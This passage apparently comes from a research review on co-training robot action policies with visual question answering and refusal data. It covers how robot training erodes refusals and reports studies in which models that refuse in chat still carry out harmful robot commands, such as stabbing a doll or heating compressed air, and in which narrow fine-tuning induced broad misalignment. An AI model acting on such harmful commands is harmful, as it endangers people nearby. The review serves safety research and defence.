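# Co-training robot action policies on safety dialogue and visual question answering data

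## Robot policies built from vision-language models

A robot action policy is a model that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. Researchers often start with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. They call the result a vision-language-action model (VLA). The further training can erase abilities the VLM had, such as holding a conversation and refusing harmful requests. Developers use co-training to try to keep those abilities. They train the model on robot recordings together with other data, for example images paired with questions and text answers (visual question answering, or VQA, data) or conversations in which a harmful request is refused.

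In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) brought co-training to robot policies, calling it co-fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two VLMs on robot recordings and on web images and text at the same time. The resulting policies handled unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms better than policies fine-tuned only on the robot recordings.

Researchers start from a VLM because robot data is scarce. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, note that robot learning has historically relied on datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train language models. A VLM already has some knowledge of what a toaster looks like and what people do with one, so the robot recordings only have to supply the movements. Brohan and colleagues found that web data helped the robot apply the motions in its recordings to new objects and newly worded instructions,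 but did not teach it new motions.

### How a VLM learns to answer and to refuse

A VLM has a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of vectors, and a language model, which takes those vectors and the words of the prompt and predicts the next token (a word or part of one). *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes how developers first train the VLM on very large collections of web text, captions and images with accompanying text. At this stage the model learns only which token tends to come next, and the training doesn't mark any requests as ones to refuse.

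Models learn to refuse requests at a later stage of training. Developers first show the model example requests with good answers (instruction tuning). They then often show it pairs of better and worse answers, so that it shifts towards the better kind. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and the simpler direct preference optimization as the usual methods for this second step. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) trains VLMs in the same order and separately checks for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

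The training set in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines harmful requests paired with refusals, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones paired with helpful answers, and general data that maintains the model's ordinary skills. Omitting the second or third kind of data each caused a different failure, so harmful requests with refusals are not enough on their own. The models also had to answer with coordinates that locate an object in the picture, which raised the question of what to put in place of the coordinates when refusing. One of the two solutions tried was to pair a verbal refusal with placeholder coordinates that no program could act on. The same question arises for a robot policy, which outputs movements instead of coordinates.

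Refusal training is an optional stage. A VLM that never went through it has few refusals to lose, whatever happens to it afterwards.

### From text to movement

Researchers call the VLM inside a robot policy its backbone. To turn a VLM into a policy, they collect demonstrations, usually by having a person steer the robot through a task while recording the camera images, joint positions and movements, along with an instruction. They then train the model by imitation to reproduce the robot's recorded movements from the camera images and the instruction.

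The policy is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(A \mid o)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $o$ the observation, which contains the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The action chunk $A = [a_1, \dots, a_H]$ contains $H$ consecutive actions. Each action $a_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as joint angles or how far to shift and turn the gripper.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *HazardArena* that standard manipulation datasets consist mainly of successfully completed tasks. This bias matters for safety because a model that learns to imitate these demonstrations is trained on hardly any examples of an instruction being declined.

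Most of these policies produce movement in one of two ways. In the older design, the backbone predicts action tokens the same way it predicts words. Each token is a discrete symbol that stands for part of a movement. Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each continuous quantity (position, rotation, gripper opening) into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token. An action became a string such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first number controls whether the episode ends, the next six specify how the gripper shifts and rotates, and the last sets how far it opens.

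Because a movement is now a piece of text, the ordinary language-model loss can train it. This is the cross-entropy loss, here in the form that Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, give it, with lighter notation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}}(\theta;\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\sum_{j=1}^{n-1} M_j \log p_\theta(x_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j})\right]$$

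Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples drawn from it. Each example $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is a sequence of image, instruction and action tokens, in that order. $p_\theta(x_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j})$ is the model's probability for the correct next token given all the tokens before it. The mask $M_j$ is 1 where the model should learn to predict the next token and 0 elsewhere, so predictions of instruction tokens don't count toward the loss. A correct token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, while a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

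The drawback is speed, because the model produces tokens one after another and a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each needs 350 tokens. Compression reduces the number of tokens, but Driess and colleagues still cite about 750 milliseconds of computing on a desktop graphics card for one second of movement.

The newer design replaces the string with an action expert, a smaller network attached to the backbone that produces continuous movements. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) added an action expert with 300 million weights to PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion, and trained it by a method called flow matching. Kadam and Parsa describe flow-matching experts as the current default in the leading systems.

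Flow matching teaches the expert to turn random noise into a movement by small steps. In training, one takes a real action chunk $A$ from a demonstration, draws a block of random numbers $\epsilon$ of the same shape from a standard normal distribution, picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise, at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstrated movement. As $\tau$ grows, the blend moves in a straight line, and its rate of change is $A-\epsilon$. The expert receives the blend and the observation and has to predict that direction:

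$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(\theta;\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{(A,o)\sim\mathcal{D},\,\tau,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\| v_\theta(A^{\tau},o)-(A-\epsilon)\right\|^2\right]$$

$v_\theta$ is the expert's prediction, the double bars with the square give the squared distance between prediction and target, and the average now runs over the random choices of $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ as well as over the demonstrations. On the robot there is no $A$ to blend in. The expert starts from noise and applies $A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau},o)$ again and again. Black and colleagues use ten steps of size $\delta = 0.1$. With perfect predictions the ten steps add up to $A-\epsilon$, and the noise has become the movement. (Their printed target, like that of Driess and colleagues, is $\epsilon - A$. The update from $\tau=0$ to $\tau=1$ needs the sign given here.)

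### The co-training loss

Co-training adds a second dataset. Let $\mathcal{D}_R$ hold the robot demonstrations and $\mathcal{D}_T$ the examples with text answers, whether these are VQA data or refusal conversations. The model then minimises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{co}}(\theta)=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_R)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_T)$$

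The loss on movements, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$, is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}}$ for a policy with action tokens and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$ for one with an action expert. Some policies learn both outputs at once, with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of robot data, so three robot samples for every text sample gives $\lambda = 0.75$. Developers can get the same effect on average without weighting the losses by filling three quarters of each training batch from $\mathcal{D}_R$ and one quarter from $\mathcal{D}_T$.

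The $\alpha$ in the loss of Driess and colleagues, which is easy to confuse with $\lambda$, sets the weight of the flow-matching error relative to the token error. It does not determine how many refusal conversations or image-question pairs the model sees.

The formula also shows which weights the text data can train. In a policy with action tokens, the same weights produce words and movements, so training on a refusal conversation adjusts the weights that move the arm. An action expert has its own weights. A refusal conversation contains no movement, so it has no flow-matching term and does not update the expert's weights. It can change the movement only by changing what the backbone passes to the expert. Experiments must determine whether either route is enough to stop a harmful movement, because the loss does not guarantee it.

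### Three meanings of safety behaviour

Researchers use "safety" to mean at least three things. One is that the model refuses in text. Another is that it internally represents a request as harmful, meaning that a pattern in its activations (the numbers passing through the network) distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The third is that the robot does not carry out the harmful act. Only the third keeps people from getting hurt, and a policy that does the first two may still carry out the act.

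Co-training could fully succeed on text and still leave a robot's actions unsafe. If someone typed "put the screwdriver into the toaster" as a question, the model might decline and warn of an electric shock. A probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, might also label the request harmful. But if the same words arrived as a robot command, the model could not refuse in words, because RT-2's software permits only action tokens in reply to a robot command, and an action expert outputs only movements. The policy could hold the arm still, but no demonstration linked holding still with danger. The demonstrations taught it to put objects into slots, so it would put the screwdriver into the toaster.

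The example is hypothetical, but experiments have shown most of what it describes. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave this instruction to seven frontier models. When asked only to describe their plan as a robot's controller, the models refused in 53 of 70 samples. When they commanded the gripper in simulation, with the same list of objects in the prompt, they never refused. Across the study's five tasks, the models refused 73% of ordinary text requests but only 18% to 25% under robot control. These were general-purpose models that operated the robot step by step and had not been fine-tuned on demonstrations, so robot training did not cause the drop. That makes the result more worrying for co-training, because a policy could keep all its chat refusals and still show the same gap.

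It is harder to establish what the models represented internally during those trials. In one case, the model seems to have recognized its target. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in every text sample to stab a baby doll, but under robot control it named the doll as its target and attempted the stab in every trial. In other cases, the models seem to have missed the danger. On the physical robot, models put a can of compressed air on a burner in 174 runs and did not mention pressure, flammability or explosion in any of them.

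Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested π0.5, a VLA that succeeded π0. They gave it kitchen tasks with a stated purpose, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The policy completed 95.4% of the tasks with a bluntly stated harmful purpose and 97.1% of those with a harmless one. A probe on its activations separated the blunt requests from the harmless ones almost perfectly. A classifier that only counted words did just as well, so the probe may have detected vocabulary rather than harm. Even so, the activations contained information that distinguished the two kinds of request, and the policy's movements did not depend on it. The policies in this study output only actions, so they could not refuse in text.

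*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found two distinct directions in the activations of text-only models, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether it judged the instructions harmful. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful instructions barely affected the harmfulness signal. A robot policy that no longer refuses may therefore still carry that signal, which is a reason to measure it separately from refusal.

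Software agents show a similar problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) observed all six of their models refusing a request in text while issuing the command that carried it out. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that the internal signal behind chat refusals weakened during action selection in four of five models. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the five, so its weakening cannot fully explain those actions.

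*Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) found that a policy's words and movements can diverge even when a single network produces both in one stream. It tested G0.5, which outputs a written plan and then action tokens. Editing the model's internal representation of "left" and "right" switched the side in 88% of the plans that named a side, but redirected none of the 35 reaches. The study tested only one model and did not examine hazards, but it counts against the assumption that a policy trained to refuse in text will also refuse in action because both use the same weights.

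A robot that leaves a harmful task undone isn't necessarily showing restraint, because it may be unable to do the task. Chen and colleagues therefore pair each hazardous task with a harmless one that needs the same movement, such as placing a power bank on a cooktop and placing it on a tray. A policy shows restraint only if it places the power bank on the tray but not on the cooktop. Karne and Balaji ran into this problem with their second policy, OpenVLA-OFT, which completed none of the 560 runs in which the instruction came with a reason. It failed on both harmless and harmful requests because it couldn't handle the extra sentence.

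## What robot training does to inherited refusals

Refusal retention, the share of the original model's refusals that remains after robot training, is roughly a ratio of two refusal rates on the same set of harmful requests:

$$\text{retention}\approx\frac{r_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}}}$$

(It is rough because a model can lose some refusals and gain others.) When $r_{\text{before}}$ is zero, the model has no refusals to retain, so developers who want a robot that refuses must teach it from scratch. This is probably the case for several well-known policies, because their developers started from a VLM with no refusal training.

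### Which backbones learned to refuse

PaliGemma, the backbone of π0 and π0.5, is the clearest case. *PaliGemma* (2024) reports that the model joins a vision encoder to the pretrained version of the language model Gemma 2B, not the instruction-tuned version. The pretrained version had not been through the tuning stage, where Gemma's safety examples were used. *TuCo* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning shapes a language model's answers, lists safety data among the material used to tune Gemma. Google's model card for the weights, *paligemma 3b pt 224*, describes a single-turn model "not meant for conversational use" that works best after fine-tuning for a specific purpose.

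For the successor, PaliGemma 2, Google removed training images whose accompanying text a classifier had flagged as insulting, obscene or hateful. Such filtering keeps some material away from a model, but it doesn't give the model examples of harmful requests being refused. Google also offers a further fine-tuned version called Mix, and the *PaliGemma 2 model card* lists its tasks as captioning, reading text in images, answering questions, and detecting and outlining objects.

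OpenVLA-OFT's backbone is Prismatic-7B, which its developers built from the pretrained Llama 2. They did not use the chat version, which has a good deal of safety training, so OpenVLA-OFT did not inherit refusals from it. The developers had compared the pretrained Llama 2 with Vicuna, a chat model that other researchers made from Llama 2, and found no significant difference on image benchmarks (p = 0.35).

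Prismatic picked up some refusals in training. Its data included 40,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had with ChatGPT and then uploaded. Many of them contain an offensive request and ChatGPT's guarded reply. When the developers left these conversations out, benchmark scores hardly changed, but a VLM built on Llama 2 gave racist answers to racist questions. *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) credits the conversations with "at least a minimal set of safeguards". The developers call their probing cursory. They give example answers but no refusal rate, and they mostly asked about racism, xenophobia and gender bias, which have little to do with how a robot arm might hurt someone.

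ShareGPT conversations can teach more than minimal refusal, though. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) reports that Vicuna's developers also started from Llama 2 and trained it on ShareGPT conversations, and *TuCo* classes Vicuna as a model tuned only to follow instructions. Yet *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) found that the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions. Presumably it had learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies. How a model was trained is therefore a poor guide to how often it refuses, and Prismatic may have had more refusals to lose than its developers thought. Its refusal rate would have to be measured to find out.

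Researchers have counted refusals by the Qwen-VL instruct models, a family of VLMs from China that robot developers also use. The documentation alone does not establish whether these models were trained to refuse. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization. Its list of fine-tuning sources covers image questions, documents, video and agent tasks, but does not mention refusals. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), on the text-only models, names harmlessness as one of the qualities rewarded during reinforcement learning. The vision models would benefit from this training only if their developers started from the finished chat model rather than an earlier stage.

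*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports that the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, when asked in ordinary text, refused 78.0% of harmful requests about innocuous images, 88.8% of questions that invited a stereotype, and 45.7% of requests that would have a robot or a person cause physical harm. VisionReasoner-7B, which other researchers derived from Qwen2.5-VL, refused 41.0%, 86.1% and 20.1%. Both models therefore have refusals that robot training could remove, but they refused least often in the physical harm category, which matters most to a robot. Even if training preserved every refusal, a policy built on Qwen3-VL-8B would accept more than half of the physically dangerous requests.

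### What fine-tuning on images did to refusals

No published study appears to have counted the refusals of such a backbone before and after robot training. The nearest evidence concerns the step before, when developers turn a text-only chat model into a VLM. As in robot training, they take a model that refuses and train it for a different purpose on a large body of mostly harmless examples, with few or no refusals.

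In an early comparison, Zong and colleagues tested Vicuna against LLaVA-v1.5, a VLM whose developers had fine-tuned Vicuna on images and instructions. They gave both models the same text with no image and counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a standard refusal phrase. On XSTest's unsafe questions, the refusal rate fell from 90.5% for the 7-billion-weight Vicuna to 73.5% for the LLaVA made from it, about 81% of the original rate. The drop was smaller for the 13-billion-weight pair, from 94.5% to 90.0%.

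A safety classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training samples as unsafe, including sexual material and prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's refusals. To test whether these samples had weakened the model's refusals, Zong and colleagues removed them and retrained it. The smaller model's refusal rate recovered only to 77.5%, so the unsafe samples explain part of the loss and the rest came from training on harmless material.

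In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 2 Chat, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and filtered harmful content out of both the text and the images they trained it on. The share of harmful answers on text-only tests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while scores on general language tests stayed about the same. The model also became less likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, with refusals falling from 68.0% to 19.6%. Similarly, LLaVA accepted 91.2% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 74.0% for Vicuna, its base model. The two changes look more like a general shift towards answering whatever the user asks than a loss of the ability to recognise harm.

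Harmful training data does far more damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight instruct version of Gemma 3, which had some safety training, on 1,500 examples in which the model makes a racially stereotyped comment about a photograph of a face. They then asked it about unrelated topics and had another model score each answer from 0 (aligned) to 100 (severely misaligned), keeping the worst of three answers. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on questions about everyday photographs and reached 41.2 on text-only questions.

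The gap between the two tests widened when the fine-tuning was lighter. Gulati and Raval used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. At rank 8, the lowest they tried, the model scored 39.1 with images but only 1.2 with text alone, which is no worse than an untouched model would score. A developer who tested this model only with typed questions would have concluded that fine-tuning had changed nothing. Robots always receive images, so text-only refusal tests could mislead in the same way.

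They also report that ten directions in the model's activations account for 60% to 70% of the variation during misaligned answers, and infer that the damage occupies a small part of the model and might be easy to target. Supporting that inference would require comparing these activations with those of an undamaged model, which may be just as concentrated. They also report that a training set with only 10% harmful examples was enough for a score of 39.12. The rank 8 result has the same score and margin of error, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

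Robot demonstrations contain no stereotypes or harmful conversations, so this study is a poor guide to the effects of ordinary robot training and is more relevant to training on contaminated data. In HazardArena, Chen and colleagues trained π0 only on safe demonstrations, and it still completed 33% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 36% of the matching harmless tasks.

### How a refusal can disappear

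Several things could go wrong when a VLM becomes a robot policy, and they call for different remedies. The simplest is that training stops using the model's text output. A policy with an action expert can train for hundreds of thousands of steps on a loss with no text term. The backbone's weights keep changing to improve action prediction, and the loss doesn't penalise the model for losing its ability to generate text.

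Lin, Arora and colleagues measured the result at the Toyota Research Institute in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026). They trained policies built on PaliGemma 2 on 523 hours of robot demonstrations, with and without other data, then removed the backbones and gave them standard tests of image understanding. Some of the scores appear below. The first four columns are percentages of correct answers, and the last is a points total out of 2,000.

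| Backbone | GQA | MMBench | SEED-Bench | RealWorldQA | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 before robot training | 31.7 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 702 |
| After robot data only | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 194 |
| Robot data and descriptions of human videos | 0.0 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 105 |
| Robot data and VQA data | 57.7 | 26 | 49 | 39 | 88 |
| All helpful data types combined | 58.0 | 56 | 63 | 47 | 1,320 |
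| PaliGemma 2 Mix, no robot training | 59.8 | 68 | 70 | 55 | 1,449 |

After training on robot data only, the model had lost all ability to generate language. The paper on ChatVLA, another policy, also reports scores of zero on question answering after robot-only training. A model in this state can't refuse anything in words, whatever it still represents internally. The usual safety scores are also unreliable for such a model, because gibberish is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. The classifier that Lee and colleagues used would probably label gibberish safe, while the phrase matching that Zong and colleagues used would count every answer as a failure.

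Co-training on VQA data restored most of the scores, and on GQA, which asks for short answers about pictures, the co-trained backbone did much better than PaliGemma 2 had before any robot training. PaliGemma 2 had also started at 1% on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, presumably because it had never learned to answer in the required form. So co-training taught question answering at least as much as it preserved it. Co-training would also have to teach this backbone to refuse, since it had no refusals to begin with.

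The row for human videos is the most instructive for anyone planning to add refusal conversations. That policy also trained on written descriptions of what people's hands were doing, yet it couldn't answer questions. If Lin and colleagues tested the version that performed best on the robot, it was still training on those descriptions at the end, so continued practice at generating text was apparently not enough to preserve question answering. The policy co-trained only on VQA data scored even lower on MME perception than the robot-only backbone. Lin and colleagues did not test refusals, but it would be optimistic to assume that training on general image questions will preserve them, since it did not preserve performance on every kind of image question.

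A second possibility is that the model can still refuse but no longer starts to. An answer tends to continue as it began, with a refusal after "I can't" or with help after "Sure". Zong and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the opening matters. When they asked models to begin each answer with "Absolutely, here's", Vicuna's failure rate on a set of harmful instructions rose from 3% to 69%. Llama 2 Chat's rose only from 0% to 7.5%, so how much the opening matters varies a good deal with the safety training.

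In a policy with action tokens, every demonstration trains the model to begin its output with an action token. If that tendency spreads from robot commands to ordinary chat, the first word of a refusal becomes very unlikely, even though the model could still complete a refusal once it was started. A policy with an action expert writes no first token when it moves, so it could develop such a tendency only from co-training text. None of the robot studies discussed here measured this effect. A simple test would be to supply the first two words of a refusal and check whether the model finishes the sentence sensibly.

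Another explanation puts the damage deeper, in the internal representations. Lee and colleagues compared the activations of Llama 2 Chat with those of the VLM they made from it while both dealt with harmful questions. Their measure was cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two activation vectors $u$ and $v$ point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the earliest layers it was close to 1. In layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to recognising and declining malicious requests, it dropped to about 0.5, and in the deepest layers to about 0.2. Similarity alone proves little, since a model that has started to comply will have different activations for that very reason.

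In a more telling follow-up, they froze the middle layers, 6 to 14, during the image training, and the model kept more of its safety. When they instead froze layers 15 to 31, where the activations had changed most, safety still declined. Changes in the middle layers therefore seem to cause some of the loss, but only some. Freezing those layers raised the share of harmless answers, averaged over text and image tests, from 24.7% to 33.6%, and most of the gain was on text.

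Lee and colleagues' experiment also rules out disuse as the explanation in their case, because the model wrote text throughout and its other language skills held up. It does not show whether the change was a shift in the opening words of responses or deeper drift. A policy trained only on robot data, by contrast, loses all its language at once, which hides any specific damage to refusals.

### Refusals that never covered the new output

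After robot training, a model may also fail to refuse because it never learned to refuse in the form of output the robot needs, even if it has forgotten nothing. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* isolates this effect by giving models the same image and harmful question twice, with no training in between, asking first for an answer in words and then for a box around the relevant object. When the request changed from words to a box, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate fell from 78.0% to 9.7% on requests about innocuous images, from 88.8% to 15.0% on stereotypes, and from 45.7% to 4.9% on physical harm.

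Telling the models that they could decline with placeholder coordinates did not close the gap. Qwen3-VL-8B refused more often on two of the three test sets, but never more than 40% of the time, and on stereotypes it refused even less than before. In VisionReasoner-7B, the activations for harmful requests for a box were close to those for ordinary harmless requests, but when the same requests asked for a text answer, the activations spread out towards the region associated with refusal. So the model seems to process a request differently when it has to answer with coordinates.

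The researchers also tried to close the gap with text refusals. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture whose safety examples were all in question-and-answer form, including 20 refusals. Text refusals rose on two of the three test sets, but refusals of requests for a box fell below the starting point on all three, to between 0% and 3%. The test measured coordinates rather than movements, and 20 examples are very few, although they were enough to change the text answers. Still, the result raises doubts about using refusal conversations to protect a robot, since movements differ from sentences even more than boxes do.

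Suppose a backbone refuses 80% of harmful requests in chat, and the policy trained from it carries out every harmful command. Robot training might have erased the refusals, or they might never have applied to commands. To tell which, a before-and-after comparison would have to test both the original backbone and the finished policy in chat and on robot-style commands. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* found a large gap between refusals in chat and refusals of robot commands in general-purpose models with no robot fine-tuning.

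### Harmful intent inside two robot policies

Karne and Balaji come closest to observing the loss inside a robot policy, although they tracked a representation of harm, not refusals. They followed two model lineages, one from the language model Gemma 2B through PaliGemma to π0.5, and the other from Llama-2-7B through Prismatic-7B to OpenVLA-OFT.

The test keeps the robot's task fixed and varies only the reason given for it. It uses five kitchen tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, with reasons written by a language model to express harmful intent at three levels of openness. For turning on the stove, the implied version mentions a cat that always settles on the stovetop and an owner who wants the cat to learn it isn't her spot. The stated version adds that the hot surface will burn her paws. In the blunt version, the speaker says they want to burn the cat. Each reason also has a harmless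 control of similar length. Two people who read a sample without knowing the levels saw harmful intent in 82% of the implied versions, 96% of the stated ones and all of the blunt ones, compared with 10% of the controls.

π0.5 ran 175 times at each level. It completed 95.4% of the runs with implied harm and 96.6% of those with stated harm, in line with its results for blunt harm and for harmless reasons. The robot turned on the stove, whatever the speaker wanted it for.

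OpenVLA-OFT failed all 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason, whether harmful or harmless. The set-up was not at fault, since the policy completed 19 of 20 runs with the bare instruction, 19 of 20 with twenty filler words added, and 69% of runs with paraphrased instructions. Yet adding a harmless reason of 12 to 14 words was enough to make it fail. Its developers had fine-tuned it on one fixed sentence per task, so it had never been trained on an instruction that included a reason.

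Since PaliGemma had no refusal training, π0.5's obedience doesn't show that robot training erased anything. The probes are more informative on that point. Karne and Balaji averaged each model's activations over the words of the instruction to get a single vector $\bar h$, and trained a logistic regression to output a score

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\bar h+b)}}$$

that should be near 1 for harmful instructions and near 0 for harmless ones. The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are all that the probe learns. It trained on blunt harm and controls from four tasks, and they tested it on the fifth.

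They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful instruction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{harmful}}>s_{\text{harmless}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{harmful}}=s_{\text{harmless}})$$

A probe that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In the language models and the VLMs the probes were almost perfect at every level. That includes PaliGemma, so a model evidently doesn't need refusal training to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. After robot training AUROC fell by these amounts:

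| Harm in the instruction | PaliGemma to π0.5 | Prismatic to OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Stated | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Blunt | 0.03 | 0.14 |

All the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. For stated harm in π0.5, the value fell from 1.00 to 0.83, so the probe ranked about one pair in six in the wrong order. The loss was greatest where the harm was least explicit. This may be partly because the probes were trained only on blunt examples. Robot training may have left implied harm represented in the model but moved it away from the direction that identifies blunt harm.

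Even the small loss for blunt harmful requests made the probe unreliable as an alarm. With a threshold set just above the highest-scoring harmless training instructions, PaliGemma's probe flagged all of the blunt requests and π0.5's flagged 16%. Each threshold was based on fewer than 50 harmless examples, so these rates are only rough estimates. Text guards, separate classifiers that screen instructions before they reach the robot, caught nearly all of the blunt requests and few of the implied ones.

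The meaning of the drop is less certain. The word-counting classifier (a bag-of-words baseline) reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, so the probes' high scores may also come from vocabulary. Karne and Balaji reply that this can't explain the drop, since every model read the same text. That's true, but it doesn't show what information was lost. Robot training may have discarded details of wording that kitchen tasks don't require, which would lower the probe's score without affecting any concept of harm. A control set that uses the same vocabulary for harmful and harmless reasons would help distinguish this from a loss of the concept of harm, but they leave that to future work.

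The policies also still contain some of the information. Karne and Balaji excluded the first quarter of each model's layers because those layers mostly encode which words are present. When they lifted that restriction, the selected probes on both robot policies were near the input and scored 0.96 to 1.00. The policies still take in the words, but a simple trace of them weakens in later layers. A more complicated probe, or one on other layers, might still find it.

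π0.5's developers trained it on web data alongside robot data. Karne and Balaji conclude that this kind of co-training is not enough, because it preserved the signal for blunt harm but not for implied harm. They suggest adding safety-relevant data to the robot training, but did not try it. However, the public checkpoints they tested had also been fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the signal for implied harm could have weakened either during the broad training with web data or during the narrower fine-tuning that followed. Running the same probes on π0.5 from before the LIBERO stage would show which it was.

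## Choosing the safety dialogue and visual question data

Karne and Balaji suggested adding safety-relevant data to robot training but did not specify what that data should contain. A developer can choose from at least five kinds of example, each of which protects something different. The table gives an invented example of each. All but the first include the same photograph of a kitchen counter with a kettle, a bottle of bleach, a chopping board and three mugs.

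| Kind of example | Input | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal conversation, text only | "How can I poison someone without them tasting it?" | "I can't help with that. If someone is in danger, please call the emergency services." |
| Harmful request with an image | "Which of these could I put in her tea to make her ill?" | "I won't help you make anyone ill." |
| Harmful household command | "Pour the bleach into the kettle." | "I won't do that, because the next person to use the kettle could swallow bleach." |
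| Harmless request that looks harmful | "How do I kill everything living on this chopping board?" | "Scrub it with hot soapy water, wipe it with diluted bleach and rinse it well." |
| General VQA | "How many mugs are on the counter?" | "Three." |

Text-only refusal conversations are the easiest to collect. They are meant to preserve the refusals a chat model learned before it was connected to a camera. Prismatic's training data included some almost by accident, among its ChatGPT conversations. These conversations are probably too narrow on their own for a robot, because Gulati and Raval found that a model can look undamaged in text and still misbehave when given a picture.

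Harmful requests with images cover cases that text-only conversations can't teach, because the words alone don't show whether the request is dangerous. HoliSafe, a safety dataset for VLMs, sorts its examples by whether the image, the text and the two together are safe. In one of its categories, the image and the text are each safe but become unsafe together. "Pour that into the kettle" is an ordinary request if the picture shows a jug of water, but a dangerous one if it shows bleach.

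Household commands are the closest to what a robot will receive, but a backbone may have few refusals of harmful ones to preserve. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* turns robot-safety rules into harmful questions, such as which object to put on a conveyor belt so that it rolls off and hits someone. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 45.7% of the physical-harm requests, but the rate depended on the target. When asked in ordinary text, the model refused 91.7% of requests aimed at people, 40.0% of those aimed at property and 28.2% of those aimed at the robot itself. A developer using this backbone would mostly preserve refusals to hurt people and teach the rest from scratch. The answers in this kind of data are sentences, so pairing a command with a refusal trajectory, a movement that doesn't carry it out, takes different data.

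Harmless requests that look harmful keep the model useful by stopping it from refusing whenever a knife or the word "kill" appears. General VQA data preserves its ability to interpret a picture and answer in words.

### Why image questions may not protect refusals

Most developers who co-train robot policies use general VQA and leave out the other four. That is reasonable if the aim is a robot that recognises more objects, but there is little reason to expect general VQA to protect refusals. The text part of the co-training loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the answers in the dataset. If the questions in that dataset are all harmless, robot training could cut the probability of a refusal after a harmful request from 0.9 to 0.01 without increasing that loss.

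VQA data preserves ordinary language ability better than it preserves refusals, because every answer exercises that ability. A model that can no longer form a sentence gets a high loss on "How many mugs are on the counter?", and training corrects it. Refusals survive only to the extent that they depend on the same weights as something the VQA data exercises. The data could also weaken refusals, since in every example the model complies with a request.

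Zong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both found that chat models refused less often after training on mostly harmless material, which fits this account. But neither group trained a robot policy. Adding VQA data to robot training might still preserve more refusals than training on robot data alone, if only because the policy can still produce text.

### Why refusals alone lead to over-refusal

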